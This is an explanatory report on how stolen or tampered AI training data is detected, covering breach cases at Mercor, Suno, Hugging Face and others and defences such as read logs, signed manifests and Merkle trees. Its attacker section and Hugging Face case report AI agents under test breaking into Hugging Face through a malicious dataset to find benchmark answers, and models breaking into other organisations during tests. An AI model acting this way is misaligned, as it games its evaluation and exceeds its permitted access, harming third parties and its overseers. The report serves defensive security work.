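# Theft of AI training data: how it is detected and how developers should respond

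## What AI developers hold and who would steal or alter it

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with a program that works through a very large number of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output comes closer to the examples or earns a better score. A training dataset is any collection of data used for this purpose, such as a copy of much of the public web or a few thousand exercises that specialists wrote to order. Developers also hold back test sets from training and use them to measure the finished model's performance.

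These collections are expensive to make but easy to copy, and outside companies often store them. Someone who copies one without permission takes something the developer paid for or promised to protect. Adding, removing or changing examples does a different harm, because it can change what a model learns. Security specialists call such changes tampering, or poisoning when the aim is to alter how the model behaves. Most defences come from ordinary computer security, but a few are specific to machine learning, such as statistical tests of whether a rival trained its model on the stolen examples.

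### The kinds of training data

Outsiders usually know little about a given model's training data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts the sources into public datasets, licensed works, other private data from third parties, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data (material that another AI model produced). Companies need not reveal the exact mix of sources or how they curate them, which the Commission regards as commercially sensitive. A finer division is more useful for deciding what to protect.

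Web text makes up most of many collections, and the developer bears most of the loss if it is stolen. Crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save their contents, gather news articles, forum threads and computer code. A thief gains little from any single page, since anyone can read it, but benefits from the developer's work in removing duplicates and junk and deciding how much of each source to keep. A stolen copy would also show which sites the developer had scraped. The European Commission asks larger companies to name only the top 10% of domains by amount of content, so a leak could give publishers outside that group evidence for a copyright claim.

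Licensed works are books, news archives, music or images that a developer pays to use, such as a publisher's back catalogue in clean digital form. A thief can resell them or train on them without paying, and the licensor loses control of works it had released to one customer on agreed terms. Court disputes give some idea of the money at stake. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5bn to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. As that case suggests, a developer may hold data that others say it had no right to take, which makes its own complaint of theft more awkward.

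For harder skills, developers pay experts. A lawyer might write out the correct analysis of a contract clause, or a doctor the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Data suppliers, companies that collect, label or write data for AI developers, recruit these experts. Mercor, a supplier in San Francisco, hires engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A competitor that obtains their work saves the cost of commissioning it. The instructions given to the experts may be worth even more, because The Next Web argues that rivals can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. This is a journalist's judgement, but a plausible one, since the instructions show what the developer counted as a good answer. Theft can also harm the experts, because suppliers keep their identity documents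 and payment details.

A typical human rating records a question, two replies from a model and which reply a person judged better. Developers use ratings to teach a model tone, length and when to refuse a request, so a thief who steals them learns how the company wants its product to behave. When the questions concern weapons or crime, the ratings also show where refusals begin, which the public has an interest in keeping from people who want to get around them.

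The theft of user conversations first harms the people who typed them. A user who asks a chatbot to improve a letter about an illness leaves a record of the illness in the log. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* describes more than 144,000 chat logs that 302.ai, a reseller of access to chatbots, left open on the internet. Some contained birth dates and home addresses. Removing names from the records helps only a little. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* explains that criminals obtained chats of users of the workplace software Notion through a supplier. Most of the records had no direct link to an account, but they still contained everything users had typed, including any passwords they had pasted in. Both cases involved a service's logs, and developers that train on conversations use similar records.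 Thieves can use them for fraud, blackmail or further break-ins.

In a reinforcement-learning task, the model attempts an exercise, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a task in which the model must build a table of revenue by region in an imitation of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Their interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, so a set of a thousand is worth between $200,000 and $2 million. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, and a leak to a second laboratory ends the exclusivity the buyer paid extra for. Tasks also reveal which skills a company means to develop next. Barber and Denain report that one reason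 laboratories build tasks themselves is to keep those priorities confidential.

Once a test set's questions and answers circulate, a model can score well because its developer trained on them, and customers or regulators can no longer tell what the score means. Leaking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, carries a second risk, because its solutions may amount to instructions for an attack. Leaks of safety tests are more serious, because a developer could train a model to pass the questions that check whether it would help make a weapon, while the model remained dangerous on questions the test left out.

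### Where the copies accumulate

If a developer orders 2,000 spreadsheet tasks from a supplier, contractors draft them on the supplier's platform, so the first copies and the rejected drafts are outside the developer's control. The supplier may also work for the developer's rivals. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one break-in there put the methods of several competitors at risk.

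The supplier then uploads the finished tasks to cloud storage, where a single wrong permission can open them to anybody. 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files this way, though Cybernews had no evidence that anyone malicious had copied them, and investigators have to distinguish exposure from theft. Reviewers next open the tasks in a labelling tool, a web application for checking and correcting data, whose operator may keep every saved version. Researchers download part of the set to their own workspaces to test it. These workspaces tend to have looser controls than central storage, and they may belong to someone else. At Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, criminals reached datasets after attacking the outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

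The tasks go from the workspace to the training cluster, the group of linked computers that trains the model. Suppliers often deliver tasks as containers, packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so one file may include the question, the grader and the simulated application. Training then makes more copies of the tasks. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, developers log the model's attempts and feed them back into later training. Barber and Denain found that successful attempts also serve as worked examples. A thief who takes only the logs may therefore get much of the task set.

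Backups are the last stage in the data's path, and they tend to remain after a developer decides to delete the data. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand advise organisations to erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them.

A thief needs only one of these copies, so the dataset is only as secure as its least protected copy. The effect of tampering depends more on which copy is altered. A change to the supplier's copy carries into everything made from it, whereas a change to a backup has no effect until someone restores from it, and by then the developer may have no clean version left.

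### Confidentiality and integrity

The US standards institute NIST defines confidentiality in its glossary as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". The Open Source Security Foundation's *CIA Triad* defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Theft breaks confidentiality and tampering breaks integrity. An intruder may do either without the other, so finding out whether one happened does not show whether the other did.

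In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other organisations, announced an intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and reported no evidence of tampering with the public ones. It did not say there whether anyone had altered the internal datasets.

A developer can restore altered data from a clean copy, but it cannot make stolen data secret again. Even after the data is restored, any model already trained on the altered version remains a problem because, as the NSA and its partners point out, whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic of the system that learns from it.

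### Copying compared with other kinds of theft

When a thief copies a dataset, the owner still has the original. The law firm Macfarlanes illustrates the difficulty with the English case of *Oxford v Moss*, in which an engineering student got hold of his forthcoming exam paper, read it and put it back. The court held that the confidential information in the paper was not property that anyone could steal under the Theft Act, though other laws cover much of what that ruling left out. The university had its paper back but could no longer use it as an exam. A developer in the same position would find nothing missing, and has to look for traces of reading and copying instead.

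Model weights, like training data, are stolen by copying, but they are much larger. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, whereas a few thousand written tasks may take up less space than a single film. A thief who has suitable computers can run stolen weights immediately, but must still train a model on stolen data. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that this training takes about $2,400 of computing per reinforcement-learning task, more than the usual price of the task. Data stays useful for longer, however. SemiAnalysis notes that laboratories buy imitation websites once, often for about $20,000 each, and reuse them for later models.

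Distillation, by contrast, means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier only has to query the other model and doesn't need its weights or training data. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges.

### Who the attackers are

Extortion groups steal data to sell it or to demand payment for keeping it private, and they don't need to understand it. After the Mercor breach, a group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and began auctioning the stolen data. Attackers commonly break in using stolen passwords and access keys. Google's investigators, whose work Greig summarises, studied criminals who hijack companies' paid access to AI models. They found that some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others who make money from it. A group that broke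 in for free computing may therefore also take datasets, or sell its access to someone who wants them. Extortionists have little use for subtle tampering, and they have to reveal themselves at some point to demand a ransom.

Competitors know better than anyone what the data is worth and have the computers to use it. They can hire a rival's employee, buy the data at a criminal auction or break in, at the risk of a lawsuit or prosecution. The accusations against the three Chinese companies concern distillation, which suggests that a rival can get part of what it wants by querying the model. But distillation will not yield a secret test set or the instructions given to raters.

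Insiders are employees and contractors who already have permission to read the data. An insider might copy a dataset before changing jobs, or rewrite a task from memory and sell it to a second customer. Some do harm without meaning to. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who asks how a company can be sure that its contractors are not using language models to do the work. A contractor who pastes a confidential task into a public chatbot has disclosed it. Insiders can also tamper with data easily, since a rater can give wrong ratings. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives.

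States can combine these methods and take their time. A government might want data to help its own developers, conversations that reveal what particular people have asked, or the chance to change how a widely used model behaves. Victims may struggle to tell whether a state is responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, it did not yet know whose model had carried it out. OpenAI turned out to be responsible, and Schneier (2026) remarked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same act by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

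AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves, carried out that intrusion. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym and went looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, Fortune (2026) reports. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. According to Schneier, the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym and a similar test. But they worked at a scale that few human intruders could match. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, spread over a weekend and many short-lived computing environments.

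The motive was familiar from training. People who build reinforcement-learning tasks told Barber and Denain that their chief worry is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without solving the problem, for instance by looking up the solution. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI lists another incident, from October 2026, in which agents attempted exploits on its website during an outside evaluation. The entry does not mention stolen data. Reference solutions and grader code are more useful to an agent pursuing a score than the customer records a criminal would take first. Some of the agents that might go after them belong to the developer and already run inside its network.

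## Recorded thefts and who noticed them

Public accounts of stolen training data come mostly from the company that lost the data, which has reason to understate the loss, and from extortionists, who have reason to exaggerate it. The strongest evidence is therefore what a company admits against its own interest and what outsiders have verified in the stolen files. Much of what the press has reported about the best-known case still lacks either kind of evidence.

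### Mercor: a supplier that several rivals shared

The intruders reached Mercor, which supplies expert-written data, through LiteLLM, a free third-party library that lets a program send requests to many AI models in one format. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two altered versions of the library to PyPI, a public store of Python software, on 24 March 2026, and PyPI withdrew them after about 40 minutes. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that they ran on their own code and that the attackers had already compromised. The altered versions could spread in that short time because many systems fetch the newest version of a library automatically. SecurityWeek estimated that thousands of organisations probably fetched one of them.

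Once installed, the altered library searched the machine for secrets such as cloud access keys, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The library did not take any datasets, but the stolen secrets could open the systems that held them.

A group called TeamPCP was behind the release. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a bulletin for the SANS Internet Storm Center, summarises what investigators at the cloud security company Wiz saw the group do with stolen keys. The group used a tool to test which keys still worked, and within 24 hours it was listing the servers, databases and storage of the companies the keys belonged to. Hartman also relays a report that the intruders entered Mercor with a stolen login for Tailscale, a service for private network connections.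 Mercor attributes the access to the malware and does not mention a login.

The first warning about LiteLLM came from a user. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company reported the release to PyPI and how somebody then tried to bury the public discussion. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the thread with spam, and the project owner's account closed it as "not planned", which could have reassured anyone who checked the project's page that afternoon. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account.

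The Next Web and the first class action against Mercor both dated the release to 27 March. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June, Mercor told affected experts that an intruder had been in some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and had downloaded data. Investigators who searched the logs only from 27 March would therefore miss the first three days of the intruder's access.

Mercor also wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the activity. But the last day of access, 30 March, was also the day the extortion group Lapsus$ listed Mercor on the site where it advertises stolen data. It is unclear from the dates whether Mercor's staff found the intruder before the listing went up or because of it. In a closing statement published the same day as the letter, Mercor (2026) included a round-the-clock monitoring and response service among the measures it had taken since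 the attack, which suggests it had no such service in March.

Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data, made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes samples the group published, including what appeared to be workplace messages and support tickets, and two videos said to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Samples show that a thief has some data, but not how much. The volume is at least feasible, since the intruder had six days and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy four terabytes in about nine hours. The Next Web presents the figure as a finding, but its breakdown relies on court filings and the hackers' statements.

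The itemised claim doesn't include any client's training dataset. Roughly three-quarters of the volume is video and identity papers, whose theft would hurt the experts most. In April Nolan described unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked, and reporting from the same period raised the fear that rivals might learn the laboratories' methods. In June Mercor stated that the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Mercor has an interest in playing down the damage, but it did admit that some customer information was affected. It gave each customer its own findings in private, so outsiders can't check how limited the effect was. A customer can judge this better, since it knows which of its projects ran on Mercor's systems and what those projects contained. This is the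 most cited theft of AI training data, but on the public evidence it may have involved fairly little of that data.

The first class action put the number of people affected at more than 40,000, whereas Mercor wrote of a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor emailed its experts about an incident in early April, but they did not learn until late June whether the intruder had taken their own data.

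Mercor's customers reacted differently. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, and a spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The same article reported at least seven class actions by 23 April. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure by early April. After Mercor closed its investigation, Meta said that it had ended the relationship as part of a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim in June that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta among them.

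Mercor's business did not suffer much. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was in talks in July to double its valuation. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, up 70%, with about 91% from companies that build AI models. A developer should not assume that fear of losing customers will make a supplier careful.

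### Suno and Mistral: stolen code

Suno sells a program that generates songs from written prompts. The public learned on 15 July 2026 that a hacker had broken into the company, because the hacker had given material to journalists. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes customer records and source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. According to the hacker, whose account Music Business Worldwide repeats, the break-in began when a program called Shai-Hulud infected an employee. Shai-Hulud spreads by itself between software projects and collects logins for cloud services and for GitHub, where programmers store code. Nobody else has confirmed this account, but it resembles the attack on Mercor, where the attackers also targeted developers' credentials first.

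The code was damaging because of what it revealed about the training data. One file recorded how many hours of audio Suno had collected from each source:

| Source, as labelled in the code | Hours of audio |
|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| free sound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |

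The total is about 382,000 hours of audio, or more than 43 years. Record companies were already suing Suno and had accused it of copying songs from YouTube, and 404 Media thinks the code confirms this. Suno had told the court that it respected paywalls when gathering music, but Deezer and the stock library Pond5 both charge for access.

The hacker didn't need any of the recordings to cause this trouble. An inventory of a dataset takes up almost no space, and for a developer whose right to the data is in dispute, it may be the most damaging thing a thief can take. Developers still need an inventory to work out what was stolen, so they have to guard it as closely as the data. Programmers tend to leave such lists in comments and notes beside the code, where many people can read them.

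A Suno spokesperson said that the company found in November 2025 that it had suffered a "limited security incident", which it quickly contained. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public register of leaked accounts, the breach happened on 25 November. If both are right, Suno noticed within five days, although it did not explain in its statement how it detected the breach. The public found out nearly eight months after the breach.

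Meanwhile, Suno had concluded that the incident mainly involved outdated code, that no sensitive personal information was lost and that privacy law didn't require it to notify individuals. Some affected customers told 404 Media that they had heard nothing. On 20 July, Have I Been Pwned added 55.3 million accounts from the breach and marked the data as verified. Most entries were email addresses, but tens of thousands of payment records included names, home addresses and the last four digits of a card. Suno either had not worked out how much data was stolen or did not regard those records as sensitive.

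The hacker, who claimed no particular motive, had estimated hundreds of thousands of customers, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Thieves who want a ransom may instead exaggerate, so an investigator who has only a thief's estimate of a theft's size should allow for it being too high or too low.

In May 2026 someone offered for sale code repositories belonging to Mistral, a French developer of AI models. Repositories may contain the same sort of inventory that embarrassed Suno, so such an offer should worry a developer even if the seller doesn't mention datasets. But an offer does not establish how the seller got the code or whether the company already knew, which are the points that matter most to an investigator.

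### Hugging Face: a dataset as the way in

According to Hugging Face's disclosure, the intruders got in during July 2026 through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company's machines automatically process uploads. Some datasets come with their own loading program, and a machine that ran this dataset's program carried out the attackers' instructions. The second weakness involved a configuration file. Software that fills in a template with text from such a file may execute commands in the text instead of copying them.

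The attackers used that program to take control of the whole machine, collected credentials for the cloud and for other groups of machines, and used them to move into several internal systems. They also reached some of the company's internal datasets. The same route exists wherever a developer accepts data from outside. For example, a supplier that delivers reinforcement-learning tasks as containers is also delivering programs that the developer's machines will run.

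Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. A language model separated real warnings from everyday noise in the security records, and several warnings together exposed the intrusion. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) dates it to 11 to 13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. Hugging Face told the public on the 16th. It also changed its alerting so that a serious warning now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

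In a post of 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to its own models under test, and Fortune reports that it contributed to the 23-page account that Hugging Face then published. The case is unusually well documented because both the victim and the party responsible for the intruder have gone on record. OpenAI had an interest in limiting its own embarrassment, but it was not bargaining over a ransom. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose computers it came from. According to Reuters, OpenAI did not detect the activity until after the intrusion was over.

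### Data left open by mistake

Thieves do not always need to break in. In 2023 Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had published a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The link opened the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private data, including more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of two employees' computers with passwords. It also let visitors change and delete files, so a stranger could have altered the models that other people were downloading. The first version of the link dated from 2020. Microsoft revoked access within two days of Wiz's report and said that no customer data was exposed.

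In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a data supplier whose customers have included Meta, Google and xAI, kept project instructions in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. Google had marked some of them as confidential, and others held contractors' names and email addresses. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, so an outsider could have changed the instructions that raters followed, and therefore the data they produced, without access to a dataset. Scale responded by switching off public sharing.

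Exposures like these involve no malicious program or stolen password for an intrusion alarm to detect, and a thief who follows the link looks like any other visitor. Unless Microsoft kept a record of every download from the start, it could not rule out that others had found the link during those years. The same applies to the reseller 302.ai and the chat logs it left open. A developer without such records has to either assume that the data was stolen or hope that nobody found it.

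### How often the victim noticed first

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic's internal network under the company's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The break-in did not involve training data. Haber's *Yapay zekâ devi hacklendi! Personel maaşları ve şirket sırları sızdı* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that Cathedral claimed to have needed less than 12 hours. Cathedral got into staff messages, meeting transcripts and salaries, but Anthropic said it could not reach users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Cathedral had always planned to report the break-in, whereas a real thief would not have told Anthropic about the activity its monitoring had not flagged.

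| Case | Way in | What was taken or exposed | Who raised the alarm, and how soon | Still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Published link that opened a whole storage account | 38 terabytes, including staff backups | Wiz, after almost three years | Whether anyone else used the link |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Documents open to anyone with the link | Clients' instructions, contractors' details | Reporters | Who else read or edited them |
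| Suno, November 2025 | Infected employee, by the hacker's account | Source code with a list of training sources, 55.3 million accounts | Suno, apparently within days; the public heard from the hacker nearly eight months later | How Suno noticed |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Poisoned LiteLLM release | Experts' personal data and some customer information | Mercor, by its own account, within six days | The four terabytes; whether client datasets were among them; whether the listing by Lapsus$ came first |
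| Mistral, May 2026 | Not established by the sale offer | Code repositories offered for sale | Not established by the sale offer | Whether the company already knew |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious uploaded dataset | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Its own monitoring, within about two days | Whether anyone altered the internal datasets |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Outside software, during an invited test | Internal messages and salaries | Its own monitoring in part, then Cathedral, the same day | How much the monitoring missed |

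Only Hugging Face and Anthropic have described alarms from their own monitoring that preceded any outside report, and Anthropic's covered only part of the activity. Mercor and Suno say they found their intruders themselves, but neither explains how. Outsiders found the exposures at Microsoft and Scale. Four of the seven victims noticed for themselves if Mercor's and Suno's claims are counted, and two if they are not.

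Neither fraction is a detection rate, because the table includes only thefts that somebody noticed and disclosed. Most of the thieves in it wanted money or attention, and the rest were researchers and an AI system whose operator admitted the theft. The thieves with the most use for training data have the least reason to reveal themselves, so a competitor that quietly trained on a copied dataset would not appear in the table, nor would a state or an employee who took files to a new job.

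Two other sets of victims give some idea of what the table misses. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Because the disclosure came from the attacker's side, it did not depend on the victims noticing. Reuters reports that two of the three had not detected anything until Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Three organisations are far too few to give a rate.

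The larger set comes from the LiteLLM attack. In August 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock reported that the attackers had gathered credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. Corgea (2026) repeats the figures from the same wave of disclosures, so it is not a second count. When Hartman wrote on 1 April, Mercor was the first victim to have confirmed a breach. AstraZeneca and Databricks, which extortionists had named, had not confirmed one.

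The theft of credentials does not prove that datasets were stolen, and many of those organisations will have changed their keys before anyone tried them. But nearly five months after the attack, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the keys still worked, even though affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced them all. Any AI developer or data supplier on that list could have lost a dataset in the meantime, even if it received no ransom demand.

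## What to record before an incident: inventories, logs and signed file lists

After a theft, a developer needs to know which files the intruder read, where other copies are and whether anyone altered the files that remain. It can learn this only from records it was already keeping. Hugging Face, for instance, could reconstruct its July intrusion because its systems had recorded the events.

### An inventory of datasets and their copies

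The entry below is for an invented set of 2,000 spreadsheet tasks that a supplier wrote to order.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Spreadsheet tasks, version 3; 2,000 tasks with graders and reference solutions |
| Owner | Head of the office-skills team, with a named deputy |
| Sensitivity | High. Cost $1.6 million; contains contractors' names |
| Legal terms | Exclusive for two years; supplier to delete drafts 30 days after delivery |
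| Suppliers | The company that wrote the tasks; the operator of the labelling tool |
| Known copies | Supplier's platform (drafts); cloud storage (master copy); labelling tool; two researchers' workspaces, until 30 November; training cluster; logs of the model's attempts; weekly backups, kept for 90 days |
| Keys and accounts that can read it | Training cluster's account; six members of staff; one key issued to the supplier, for uploads only |
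| Read logs | On for cloud storage since the first delivery; none from the labelling tool |
| Signed file list | Version 3, signed on 3 September; a copy with the legal department |

The owner should be a person, because somebody may have to decide in the middle of the night whether to stop a training run. The list of copies is the hardest field to keep accurate because researchers make copies without telling anyone. An end date for each workspace copy helps by giving the owner a reason to ask about that copy. An entry such as "none from the labelling tool" is also useful, because investigators will then know to treat everything in the tool as possibly stolen.

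The sensitivity field determines how much protection the other copies get. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to classify data by sensitivity and match encryption and access controls to each class. They add that an AI system's output should generally have the same class as its input. The logs of the model's attempts at the spreadsheet tasks therefore need the same protection as the tasks.

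After what happened to Suno, few people should be able to open the whole inventory. The security team also needs a copy outside the company network, in case an intruder is reading the network or has locked everyone out of it.

### Logs of every read

A read log records each time someone opens a stored file, with the time, account, network address and file name. The large cloud companies all offer one, but for ordinary file storage the customer has to turn it on. AWS's *Logging data events*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service, states that the logging tool CloudTrail leaves out reads of stored files by default and that recording them costs extra. The tool's built-in event history omits them too, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. By default, customers get a record of changes to the account, such as someone creating or deleting a storage area. After a theft, a developer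 could therefore find a log that looks complete but has no record of the theft.

Google's equivalent, the Data Access log, is off by default for every service except some parts of its database product BigQuery. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains how to turn it on. Microsoft's Azure collects resource logs only after the customer creates a setting for them (Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings*). For file storage, Microsoft divides these logs into reads, writes and deletions, and charges for exporting each.

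Logging charges give customers a reason to leave out reads, which are the most numerous entries. AWS lets customers record only writes, but such a log would not reveal theft, only tampering. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* suggests excluding Data Access logs when they use up the free allowance. A better way to save money is to log everything for a few datasets. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security advice, recommends recording reads and writes wherever a customer stores sensitive or business-critical data. Developers can also reduce the number of entries by storing data in fewer, larger files. A training run that goes once through a million files produces at least a million entries. At two kilobytes each, a million entries take up two gigabytes, which is very little compared with the data.

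Google Cloud's access logs do not cover files that are open to the public, so they miss downloads of data made public by accident. Google also removes the user's email and network address from the log entries for some downloads made through a web browser. For both cases, it directs customers to a separate product, usage logs. When a whole training cluster reads data through one account, the log shows that the cluster opened a file but not which job or researcher was responsible. Google Cloud lets programs attach up to four labels to each request, such as a job name or the reason for access. These labels help to sort legitimate requests, but they prove little about other requests because the program making the request writes them, and an intruder can copy a plausible one.

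How long a developer should keep logs depends on how long thefts go unnoticed. Microsoft's link was open for almost three years, and a twelve-month log would have covered only the last third of that time. Three years is a reasonable minimum for logs of a developer's most valuable datasets. Since the logs record when named employees were working, privacy law may limit how long a company can keep them in full. After a year, the company could reduce them to daily totals of files and bytes for each account, which would still show that someone had copied a large amount of data.

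An intruder with administrator rights may try to erase the evidence. Google Cloud does not let anyone turn off its log of administrative changes, so switching off the read log should leave an entry there, but existing read logs need their own protection. A developer can send them, as they are written, to a separate cloud account that no one who runs the training systems can log in to. It can also put a retention lock on the files so that no one can delete them before a set date. The lock has to be permanent, because Google Cloud allows a retention period to be overridden if the owner has not locked it. Sending logs elsewhere can also expose them. Google normally requires a special role to read Data Access logs, but once a developer moves them to its own storage, anyone with access to that storage can read them and learn which datasets the developer uses most.

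### Hashes, signatures and the manifest

Logs show who wrote to a file. To check whether its contents have changed, a developer can use a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the whole file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. A developer that kept the hash can therefore check the file years later without a spare copy.

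An intruder who changes a file can also replace a hash stored next to it, so the owner adds a digital signature to the list of hashes. The owner calculates the signature from the list using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact list, but cannot use the public key to sign another. A signed list of a dataset's files and their hashes is called a manifest.

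Truffle Security publishes a signed list of hashes with each version of TruffleHog, its program for finding leaked passwords. The company tells users to check the signature on the list first, then compare the list with the files they downloaded. The command for the second step ignores files that are on the list but missing from the folder, which suits someone who wants only one of several files. A developer who used the same command on a dataset would overlook a deleted shard (one of the many files a large dataset is split into). The command does not look for extra files either, so the developer also has to compare the names in the folder with those on the list.

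A signature can be trusted only while the private key stays secret. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the compromised scanner could read the secrets in LiteLLM's automated build system, including the tokens for publishing on PyPI. If a signing key had been stored there too, the attackers could have validly signed their versions. Developers should therefore keep the key for a dataset's manifest off the machines that process the data, and have a person approve each signature.

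For large datasets, developers often use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose a dataset has eight shards with the hashes A to H. A program joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same for the other pairs, then for the pairs of pairs, until it reaches the last hash, called the root. The owner needs to sign only the root. If someone then alters the sixth shard, its hash F changes, and so do EF, EFGH and the root.

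| Level | Values when the owner signed | Values after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | R | **R′** |
| Four shards each | ABCD, EFGH | ABCD, **EFGH′** |
| Two shards each | AB, CD, EF, GH | AB, CD, **EF′**, GH |
| One shard each | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D, E, **F′**, G, H |

The investigator compares the roots and sees that something has changed. On the next level ABCD still matches, so the altered shard is among the last four. EF does not match, so the investigator compares E and F and finds that F, the sixth shard, has changed. Each level halves the number of candidates, so eight shards take three levels below the root and a million take 20 (2^20 is 1,048,576). If someone altered several shards, the investigator follows each mismatch down separately.

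The tree shortens the comparison, but the program still has to read every shard to calculate the current hashes. At one gigabyte per second, reading 100 terabytes would take one machine almost 28 hours, or a hundred machines about 17 minutes. Comparing a plain list of a million hashes then takes only a moment. The tree is more useful when two parties hold copies in different places. A supplier and a developer can find a single mismatch by exchanging about 40 hashes, or 1.3 kilobytes, instead of a 32-megabyte list. A developer can also prove that a leaked shard belonged to a dataset it had signed by producing the shard and 20 hashes, without revealing any other part of the data.

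A developer can easily store a hash for each of 2,000 expert-written tasks, but for billions of web pages it may store only one hash per shard. A shard's hash does not show which of its examples changed.

The NSA and its partners want organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who later revises it sign the revision. Organisations should add updated examples to the database as new entries and document the change, so that the old version survives. When a training run opens the database, the software should check its certificate. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database. This rule is strict, because the check can also fail when someone has forgotten to renew the certificate, and an idle training cluster is expensive. It is still sensible for data whose alteration would be hard to detect afterwards.

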